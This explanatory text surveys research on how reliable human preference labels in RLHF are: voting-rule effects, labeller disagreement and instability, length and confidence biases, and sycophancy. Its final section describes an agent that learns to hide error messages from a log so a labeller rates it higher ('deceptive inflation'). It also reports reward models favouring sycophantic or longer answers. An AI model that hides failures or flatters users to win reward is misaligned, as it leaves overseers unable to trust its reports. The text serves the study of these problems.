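A reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs provably ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. If A and B are the only answers and 60% of people prefer A, their Borda counts are 60% and 40%, so the model ranks the majority's choice first.

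A third answer can reverse the result. Suppose C is a slightly worse version of B. Everyone prefers B to C, the 60% prefer A to both, and the 40% prefer both to A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70%. B now gets the higher reward, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The winner depends partly on which other answers the developers happened to sample. The rule also gives A's supporters a reason to lie, since they could lower B's average by claiming to prefer C to B.

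Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted reward does rank answers by average benefit when the variation between people amounts to the same kind of random noise for every answer. That condition may be close enough to true for many ordinary requests. It fails when one answer matters a great deal to a few people, and this may not be visible in the comparisons. If the 40% gained only 0.5 from B instead of 5, every label would be the same, but A would now have the higher average benefit, 0.6 against 0.2. No method can distinguish the two situations from these labels alone.

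Less consistent labellers would help here. Suppose each labeller chooses with the randomness of the Bradley-Terry model, using their own gains as the rewards. The 60% have little at stake and pick A only 73% of the time, while the 40% pick B more than 99% of the time. B then gets about 56% of the labels, and the fitted reward favours it by 0.24. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, explain that many noisy comparisons from one person would reveal how strongly that person prefers each answer. Pooled labels are less informative, because the data don't identify the labellers and may include only one comparison from each. In this example the fitted reward ranks the answers correctly, but the gap of 0.24 is far smaller than the true difference in average benefit of 1.4.

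Average benefit is a debatable standard because it assumes that one person's gain of 5 can be compared with another person's gain of 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### How much disagreement is noise

Developers often treat a minority label as a random error. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on the datasets MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four labellers each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five labellers each. Labellers disagreed on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even though the researchers left out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

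The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and gave each pair one or more causes. These were some of the most common:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

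In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 53 words and the other 356. Labellers can choose differently here without either being mistaken, because they want different things, and more labels would not remove the disagreement. The exact percentages are less certain, because the researchers agreed only moderately when they assigned causes.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, attribute more of the disagreement to the task and the choice of labellers. They asked 33 people on a graduate computer science course to judge 720 items from Anthropic's data, and deliberately did not define "quality". Each person rated answers one at a time and, on another occasion, chose between the same answers in pairs. In the paired format, the two labellers judging each item gave the same verdict on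 59% of items, counting "no preference" as a verdict. The items they disagreed on most in one format were mostly different from those they disagreed on most in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous under all conditions, but with only two people judging each item, some of the change between formats is probably due to chance.

In theory, a reward model should score two answers close together when people disagree about which is better, as it does in the 60/40 example. Zhang and colleagues found that, on new pairs, trained reward models scored the answers about as far apart when labellers disagreed as when they agreed. When the researchers used small gaps between scores to predict disagreement, their Bradley-Terry models had a ROC-AUC between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

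Reward models can favour one answer as strongly when annotators disagree as when they agree. A policy trained on these scores can therefore receive as much reward for taking a side on a divisive question as for getting an uncontroversial one right. One possible cause is that developers often keep only the majority vote, so a three-to-one split looks the same as a unanimous choice, but training on every individual label did not solve the problem. LLM judges behave similarly. The one that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref named a winner in 73.8% of disputed pairs and 73.1% of pairs with strong agreement.

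### Different values and different readings

Labellers can also disagree because they understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

Suppose a user writes that they have failed an exam. One answer consoles them, and the other explains how to resit. Two labellers might both think comfort matters more at such a moment, yet choose differently because one of them takes "helpful" to mean "gives the user something to do". Their disagreement is then about what the word means. If they agreed on its meaning but one cared more about comfort, they would differ in their values. In both cases, the data contain one vote for each answer.

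Developers can respond to a real difference in values by giving different users different answers, but if labellers have read the question differently, the developers should rewrite it. Asking the same person again will not reveal a difference in reading, just as it did not expose the labeller who never opens a link. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing labellers about how they understand the criteria. They also suggest differential item functioning, a statistical test from psychology that looks for questions that groups answer differently even when their members are alike on the quality being measured.

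People can agree about what each criterion means and still weigh the criteria differently. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, studied this in peer reviews for the AI conference ICLR 2026. Reviewers scored each paper for contribution, soundness and presentation, and also gave it an overall score. Kitch and Shah estimated how reviewers as a group turned the three scores into the overall one, and how far each review departed from that pattern. Under a simplified model of the conference's decisions, nearly 16% of decisions would have been different without these departures. This calculation can't be done with preference labels that record only the overall choice.

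Different readings of "helpful" and "harmless" may also explain some of the pairs on which the reward model in *SEAL* disagreed with the human label. On pairs where it disagreed both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label only 34% of the time, compared with 86% on pairs where the reward model agreed both times. Revel and colleagues infer that the two models share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the labellers'. Anthropic had left both terms undefined, so the labellers probably interpreted them in different ways themselves. But labelling mistakes could produce the same pattern.

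### Guidelines and the claim to learn "human values"

Developers write guidelines partly to reduce these differences in reading, but guidelines also change whose values a label expresses. For example, the OpenAI reviewer who enjoys emojis has to mark them down. Similarly, the 77% agreement between labellers and researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study partly measures how well the labellers had learned the researchers' standard.

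No guide settles every case. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), a labeller still has to interpret the request, work out which principles apply, decide which takes priority if they conflict, and only then choose an answer. Principles such as "avoid harm" and "respect free speech" do not specify how to weigh one against the other when a user asks for, say, a cruel joke about a politician.

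*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) measures how much freedom labellers have to decide which answer is better. It compares them to judges, who also have to apply vague and conflicting principles. It finds that this freedom is excessive in two datasets, one of them Anthropic's. Labellers can therefore set priorities that nobody has written down. If they repeatedly choose helpfulness over a competing principle, the reward model can learn that ranking even if the developer never endorsed it.

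A reward model therefore learns the developer's values where the labelling guide is clear and labellers follow it, and the priorities of the labellers the developer hired where the guide is vague or contradicts itself. These are "human values" only in the sense that people made the judgments, and the term is misleading if it suggests that the model has learned what people in general care about.

A written standard can be justified. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that norms for a good assistant are a better target than contractors' private tastes, and a guide can state such norms openly enough for people to criticise them. But they also want the people affected to agree on those norms, and a guide that a company writes alone does not meet that condition.

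## Whether the same labeller gives the same answer twice

Most preference datasets can't show whether a labeller would make the same choice again, because the same person rarely sees the same pair twice. To find out, researchers have to look for accidental repeats in existing data or ask the same people again. Survey researchers and psychologists have been repeating other kinds of question in this way for sixty years, and their results give some reason to doubt that a second answer will match the first.

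### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, a person's earlier answer poorly predicted the later one. Converse thought many people had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this research to RLHF, cite later work suggesting that people do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey greatly changes the distribution of answers.

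The psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem in 1995. People often have no ready-made ranking of the options, so they form a preference while answering, based on whichever considerations seem relevant at that moment. This constructed preference does reflect something they care about, but they may care about several things the question touches on, and a different one can come to mind next time.

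In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often chose a bet that was likely to win a small sum over a long shot with a large prize, yet put a higher price on the long shot when they valued the bets separately. This is called a preference reversal. If labellers behave the same way, they could prefer answer A in a direct comparison but give answer B the higher score when they score the answers separately, even though their values haven't changed.

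These findings may not fully apply to preference labels. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete answers, as a labeller does, is often easier than stating a view on an abstract policy.

Some instability is also compatible with the Bradley-Terry model. If a labeller would pick answer A over answer B 75% of the time, a reward gap of ln 3 represents that weak preference correctly. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for many constructed preferences. They object when there is no preference to measure, or when the choice depends on something the reward model should not learn, such as the wording of a prompt or the order of the answers. Having no preference may be the lesser problem. If people who don't care choose at random, their labels pull the reward gap towards zero, which is correct when nobody prefers either answer.

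### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for cases where the same person had rated similar items. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies by how much they liked them. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harm. The researchers used a language model to find prompts with similar meanings, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores.

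| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median labeller | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Many of these differences may not be mistakes. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the chatbot's replies were different, so the labeller may have given the better reply a higher score. But the true rate of inconsistency in PRISM could be higher than 19.9%. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, the researchers found that 54.9% of a far larger pool of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent, and they don't clearly explain how the two pools differ.

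The PluriHarms figures come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered three of those pairs equivalent. In each of the other four, one prompt was more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat, so a careful labeller should score the two prompts differently. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs of scores, the researchers themselves mark the difference as correct.

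The three equivalent pairs are a better test of whether people give the same answer to the same question.

| What both prompts ask about | Labellers whose scores differed by more than 30 points | Average scores for the two wordings |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

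Across the three, 29% of labellers' paired scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. One person gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the equivalence of the reactor pair is debatable. One prompt is about how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other is about how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Some labellers may have taken the second for an engineering question.

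PRISM also contains exact repeats, where the same person scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same chatbot more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, with an average difference of 35, and classified them by apparent cause.

| Apparent cause | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
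| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as careless reading | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's sentence | 91 and 50 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores differed, so the 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the inconsistent cases, not of all labels. The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers called a case a non-attitude when they could not think of a plausible preference about the exchange. All 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in that group.

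The repeats also do little to test the view of Ghafouri and colleagues that judgments are least stable on questions of value. Only four of the 44 cases involved such a question, and nobody knows how many replies to such questions people scored consistently. The evidence for their view comes mainly from the older survey research.

Ratings can also change when preferences do not. A labeller in a generous mood may score every reply 20 points higher than the day before and still prefer the same one of any two. Asking labellers to compare replies removes that kind of shift, but not the ambiguity in the Kanye West example. Someone who finds the neutral reply balanced on Monday and evasive on Tuesday might prefer it to a blunt reply only on Monday.

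### Whether inconsistent labellers change the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that random errors in judgments of harm do not cancel out when developers pool the labels. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent labellers from the PluriHarms dataset, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

For this analysis, the researchers measured how consistently each labeller scored prompts on the same theme, rather than repeating items. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each labeller and theme, the researchers divided the variance of the person's scores within the theme by the variance expected from the same number of that person's scores drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means that someone's scores for self-harm prompts, for example, vary as much as their scores in general, while a ratio well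 below 1 means that they score those prompts alike. The average labeller had a ratio below 1, so the ratings were not random.

Labellers with below-median inconsistency ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did. The correlation between a labeller's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes the pooled verdicts more permissive.

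The measure itself may explain part of this link. Suppose one labeller gives every self-harm prompt 100 and every harmless prompt 10. Their self-harm scores don't vary, so their ratio for the theme is zero. Another labeller scores self-harm prompts between 40 and 100 according to how dangerous they are. This second labeller has a higher ratio and a lower average, but may well be more careful.

People who give uniformly high scores also have less room to vary, because the scale stops at 100. Dividing by each person's overall variance corrects for some of this, but not in the example, where the low scores for harmless prompts keep the first labeller's overall variance high.

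Removing "inconsistent" labellers may therefore partly mean replacing a mixed panel with a stricter one. No independent standard shows which verdicts were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model. It is also unclear how they arrived at 18.6%. Their appendix describes simulated panels of five, in which verdicts flipped for 17 prompts when all the panellists were consistent and for 11 when all were inconsistent. It does not connect these counts to the percentage.

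The researchers also tried to predict which labellers would be inconsistent, but age, education, politics and several psychological measures explained very little. The ratio varied more between themes than between labellers, which suggests that developers could not solve the problem by screening applicants on such traits.

### The same comparison three days later

Retests of actual comparisons are more relevant to reward modelling, but they are rare. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small one. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored memories about the user, and the other did not. Participants had five options, ranging from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

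| First judgment | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

These people failed to repeat about a third of their choices, even though they were judging answers to their own questions and should have known what they wanted. Weak preferences changed more often than strong ones, as the Bradley-Terry model would predict, but the sample is too small to confirm the difference. A simple significance test gives a p-value of about 0.17, and it treats the 75 comparisons as independent although they came from only ten people. Moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counted as a change, so outright reversals may be less common than the table suggests.

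A repeat rate of 68% can occur when only 20% of labels, not 32%, go against the labeller's usual preference. Suppose a labeller judges the same pair of answers twice, independently, and picks the one they usually favour 80% of the time. The two choices will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the right reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. If participants remembered some of their first choices, however, their judgment was less stable than the repeat rate suggests.

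The researchers tested their reward model only on pairs where the user had called one answer much better. The model predicted 72.8% of those choices, about the same rate at which the returning participants repeated their own strong preferences. Leaving out the other pairs makes the test labels more reliable, but the result doesn't show how well the model predicts slight preferences.

### Explaining a choice nobody made

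Even when people choose consistently, they may not know why they chose as they did. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with a technique from psychology in which the experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice. In the original version, people chose between photographs of faces. When the experimenter handed them the one they had rejected, they noticed at the time in only 13% of cases. Psychologists call this failure "choice blindness".

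Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's comparison data. For half of the pairs, a new page then showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the participant to explain the choice. On four of those pages, the answer was the one the participant had rejected. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 did not detect any.

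In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The swap came after the participant had chosen, so a dataset of those choices would have contained the right labels. The experiment shows that people can have a weak grasp of what they chose or why, but it does not show that ordinary preference labels are wrong. A labeller can choose for a good reason, forget it a minute later, and write down another that only sounds plausible.

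This is a bigger problem for methods that collect reasons as well as choices, as OpenAI's contractor project does. The written reason may describe whatever text is on the screen rather than what led to the choice.

The 91% also depends on a strict definition of detection. A participant had to state explicitly that the answer on the page was not the one they had chosen. Criticising the answer was not enough. Wu also classified what each explanation was about:

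| Content of the explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Says that the answer is not the one chosen | 9.0% |
| Fits the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Fits the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

Participants whose explanations fit their original choice may have remembered it and not read the new page closely. In about a fifth of the swaps, participants clearly defended the answer they had rejected. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Language models did the initial coding, though Wu reports a manual check of the classification by content.

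Labellers on professional platforms can often still see both answers while they explain their choice, which would make a swap easier to notice. Wu cites earlier experiments in which a swap changed later behaviour, including which faces people preferred and how they intended to vote. A labeller who has just defended the answer they rejected might choose it next time, but Wu did not show anyone the same pair again. Wu also deliberately corrupted labels to measure the damage that wrong labels do, but this experiment does not measure how often people produce them.

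### Wording, beliefs and the labeller's state

A labeller's choice can also change when something around the task changes, such as the wording of the instructions. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, hired ten experienced freelancers to rate items under several rewordings of the same instructions. The ratings matched 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged 0.71. The wording can't explain all of the disagreement, since people also disagree under identical instructions.

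An earlier study that Subasic and colleagues cite gives a better idea of the effect of wording. Rewording the guidelines lowered kappa fairly modestly, from 0.81 to 0.72, although the labellers agreed that the task was the same. The large swings in PluriHarms may have a different cause, because there the wording changed in the prompts people judged, not in the instructions.

A labeller's answer can also depend on what they believe about the AI system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A labeller who trusts the car may prefer the cliff road, while another who has the same priorities about speed and safety may prefer the inland road because they expect the car to make mistakes.

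To test this, the researchers first showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well, and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The driving was legal in all of them, but one clip in each pair showed a faster and riskier manoeuvre. Attention checks and random removals to balance the groups left 46 people in each. The researchers analysed only the answers given with extreme confidence.

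People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If you draw one person at random from each group, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the less cautious ones. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

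The study compared different people and did not ask anyone the same question twice, so it is only indirect evidence about stability. It does suggest that a labeller could judge the same pair differently after watching the system improve or fail. That change would not necessarily be a mistake. Dandekar and colleagues argue that labels should account for what the system can do, since a good route for a skilled driver can be disastrous for a clumsy one.

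In a small simulated grid world with a cliff, an agent that made no random moves earned an average return of 7.92 when the simulated labeller knew this. When the labeller assumed that the agent would act at random half the time, the agent earned an average of only 3.47.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that the labeller's condition affects the labels. They suggest that people under lasting stress or distress may come to reward different answers, such as ones that immediately offer strong emotional validation. Many labellers work under similar conditions, so their preferences might shift in the same direction.

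So far this is only a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and less from people who rank ordinary answers. Workers may move between these tasks and carry the strain with them. Public datasets can't easily test the hypothesis because they usually leave out how long someone had been working, what they had read earlier, and whether they had taken a break.

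### How averages can be stable when individual answers are not

Averages of many preference labels can be very stable. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where people prefer to see an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. They took 258 conversations and placed the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it, or after it. People compared every pair of positions, with and without a label marking the advertisement as sponsored.

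The researchers then split the conversations at random into two halves and estimated the popularity of the four positions from each half. The split-half reliability, which measures how closely the two sets of estimates agree and equals 1 for a perfect match, was 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones.

These figures don't contradict the 68% repeat rate, because nobody in this test had to repeat a judgment. With 258 conversations, each position appears in 774 comparisons under each condition, or about 387 in each half of the data. With that many comparisons, a few dozen people could change their minds in each direction without much effect on the result.

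Pooling even a few labellers' choices makes the result more consistent. A labeller who picks their favoured answer 80% of the time repeats a choice 68% of the time. If five such labellers favour the same answer and choose independently, their majority verdict will be the same on two occasions about 89% of the time. With 25 of them, the figure is over 99%, although each labeller still repeats a choice only 68% of the time.

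In the PluriHarms ratings, for example, more than a fifth of labellers changed their score by over 30 points between two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app, but the average moved by only 1.1 points. Some people scored the first wording higher and others the second, so the differences almost cancelled out. For the two reactor prompts, a similar share of labellers changed their scores by that much, but the average fell by 14.9 points because more of those changes went in the same direction.

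Averaging fails in the same way if the labellers' condition, such as tiredness, shifts their choices in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this can happen even when the labellers never influence one another. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer answer A when rested and 80% when tired, and half of the labels come from tired people. As developers collect more labels, the share favouring A will approach 70%, not the 60% they would get from rested labellers.

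A reward model also learns from many similar pairs at once, so random reversals should do little harm to broad patterns that appear in thousands of labels, such as a dislike of advertisements in a certain place. They matter more for distinctions that depend on a few labels, such as whether a neutral reply to a particular political question is balanced or evasive.

High split-half reliability can't rule out an error that the labellers share, because both halves of the data would contain it.

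## Systematic errors in preference labels

Errors that most labellers share do not cancel out. The best-measured ones are preferences for answers that are long, sound confident or agree with the user. Each has only a modest effect on a single comparison.

### Length and formatting

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how often they could identify the preferred answer in three datasets by always guessing the longer one. This was right 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, where people compared long answers to general questions, and 59.6% of the time on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes. It was right 63.1% of the time on the third dataset, but no person had chosen between those answers, so that figure is not evidence about human preferences.

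A share of 55.7% corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.557 / 0.443), or about 0.23. Preferring longer answers isn't obviously a mistake, since they often contain more of what the user needs. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that people's ratings rose with length until the answers became repetitive.

The reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on the WebGPT labels relied on length much more than the labellers had. Among eight answers to the same prompt, its scores correlated with length at 0.72 on average. It agreed with 61.5% of new labels, only about six points better than always picking the longer answer. When the researchers rebalanced the training data so that length no longer favoured either answer, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so there was apparently little else in those labels that the model could learn.

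The researchers also trained a policy with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. LLM judges preferred its answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model. The judges may favour length themselves, but that can't fully explain the result. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time, although these answers were longer on average than the trained policy's.

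*DynaCF* (2026) describes this as shortcut learning, in which a model relies on features that predict its training labels but are not what the labels were meant to measure. Some shortcuts are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks.

Some of these tastes don't come from the labellers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how often people and reward models favoured the version of an answer that had more of a particular feature. The mismatch was about 15% for structured formatting, so people seem to share much of that taste. It was over 50% for jargon and for vague statements, so reward models' high scores for jargon are mostly not due to the labellers. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models are also sensitive to the writing styles of particular families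 of language models, which few labellers are likely to have had in mind.

People do reject long or heavily formatted answers when they have a reason to. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set made entirely of such cases, taken from users' votes on Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. But correcting for length alone may not help much. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that this correction can redirect training towards other features associated with apparent quality, most likely agreement with the user and expressed confidence.

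### Confident tone and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues studied confidence by telling language models to answer in different tones. One hidden instruction asked for a cautious, uncertain answer and another for an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers without knowing about the instructions. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the shares of answers marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

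| Tone requested | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each tone, so their figures are rough, and they were testing their own hypothesis. Even so, a difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is hard to explain by chance. The workers' instructions also asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

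Workers' general impression of an answer seems to affect how factual they judge it to be. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed workers an answer to a different prompt. Workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement less true.

Errors that raters miss have little influence on their overall ratings. In a separate experiment on 900 answers, one group of workers marked ten kinds of error and another group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Some of that difference may come from the method, because the workers who marked errors probably missed many of them. Ratings also had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive an answer sounded. This could mean that assertiveness raises ratings,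 but Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may simply sound more assertive.

Suppose a user asks which planet has the most moons. Answer A reads, "Jupiter has the most moons of any planet, because its powerful gravity captures passing objects." Answer B reads, "Probably Saturn, though the count keeps changing as astronomers find more." B is right, but A sounds more certain and gives a reason.

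This example assumes that labellers who notice A's mistake always choose B, and that 70% of those who don't notice it choose A for its tone. If the crowdworkers in the table raised no false alarms, they caught about 2.2 / 24.6, or 9%, of the errors in authoritative answers. At that rate, A gets 0.91 × 0.70, or about 64%, of the labels, and the fitted reward is about 0.56 higher for the wrong answer. The correct answer gets a majority of the labels only if more than about 29% of labellers notice the mistake.

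The labellers in this example treat a confident tone as a sign that an answer is correct when they haven't checked it, even though none of them values confidence above truth. This is often reasonable, because people who know a subject tend to sound surer. But a language model can sound confident whether or not its facts are right.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes or wants to hear, even when it is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for its origin in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and how well each answer matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with the others held constant. Together,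 the features predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs set aside for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%, which is about the advantage longer answers had in WebGPT.

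However, the 2023 analysis did not separate agreement with users who were right, which is not a fault, from agreement with users who were wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated them in three human datasets, using a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table's first three columns compare the preferred answer with the rejected one, and the last column leaves out the ties.

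| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | More agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this preference for agreeable answers is harmless. When the user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost in all three datasets, by 14.5 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer still won more often in Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 points, and in Anthropic's data, by 3.4 points, but it lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment.

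These differences may depend on who the answer is addressed to. Chatbot Arena's voters are users judging replies to their own messages, while Anthropic's crowdworkers judged as if they had written the requests. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of diverse values. But the datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. The margins could also partly reflect other features that tend to come with agreement, such as length.

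Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that labellers generally like flattery and models learn it from them. A reward model could still overgeneralise from correct labels. If most users in a dataset are right, labellers will correctly favour answers that agree with them, and the model may score agreement highly even when a user is wrong.

Labellers can also choose a sycophantic answer without wanting to please the user. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that explained the mistake and a persuasive one that endorsed it. They were not the user, so the endorsement didn't flatter them. The researchers didn't let them check facts online or by other means. They usually chose the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception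 was harder to recognise.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 also sometimes preferred sycophantic answers to truthful ones. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer above a truthful answer with a full explanation 45% of the time. When the truthful answer was a short correction with no explanation, the sycophantic answer scored higher for 95% of misconceptions. The test was severe because the researchers had used a related reward model to pick each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

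### When labellers see only part of what happened

An AI system's work is harder to check when the system acts as well as writes. A user who asks a chatbot to search the web sees the reply but may not see the pages behind it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF learns from people who see only part of what the system did.

In one model, the labeller sees only an observation, such as a log file, not the full sequence of events. She forms a belief about what probably happened and estimates how good each possibility would be. She then chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using the average of those estimates in place of the true values. Standard RLHF assumes she saw everything, so with enough labels it learns how good each sequence of events looks to her rather than how good it is.

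In one example, an AI agent is installing graphics software. A failed installation normally leaves an error in the log, but the agent can add a command that hides error messages. An empty log could then mean that the installation failed silently or that the agent never tried.

The values in this example are invented. Suppose the labeller assigns −5 to a visible failure, −6 to a hidden failure because it is harder to fix, and 0 to no attempt. When she sees an empty log, she thinks there is a 10% chance that it hides a failure, so its expected value to her is 0.1 × (−6), or −0.6. She will prefer the empty log to an honest error message with probability σ(−0.6 + 5), or about 99%, even if the log does hide a failure, which she considers worse than a visible one. She would be more likely to prefer the error message only if she thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83%.

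Lang and colleagues call this result "deceptive inflation". Under their definition, the trained policy looks better to the labeller than the truly best policy does, and she overestimates its results by more on average. The definition does not require the AI system to intend to deceive anyone.

A second example shows the problem with a suspicious labeller. A successful installation leaves no message by default, but the agent can choose to print a long, detailed log, which the labeller dislikes reading. If she tends to assume that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent will learn to print the log anyway. The researchers call this "overjustification", because the agent produces a worse result for her to avoid being underrated.

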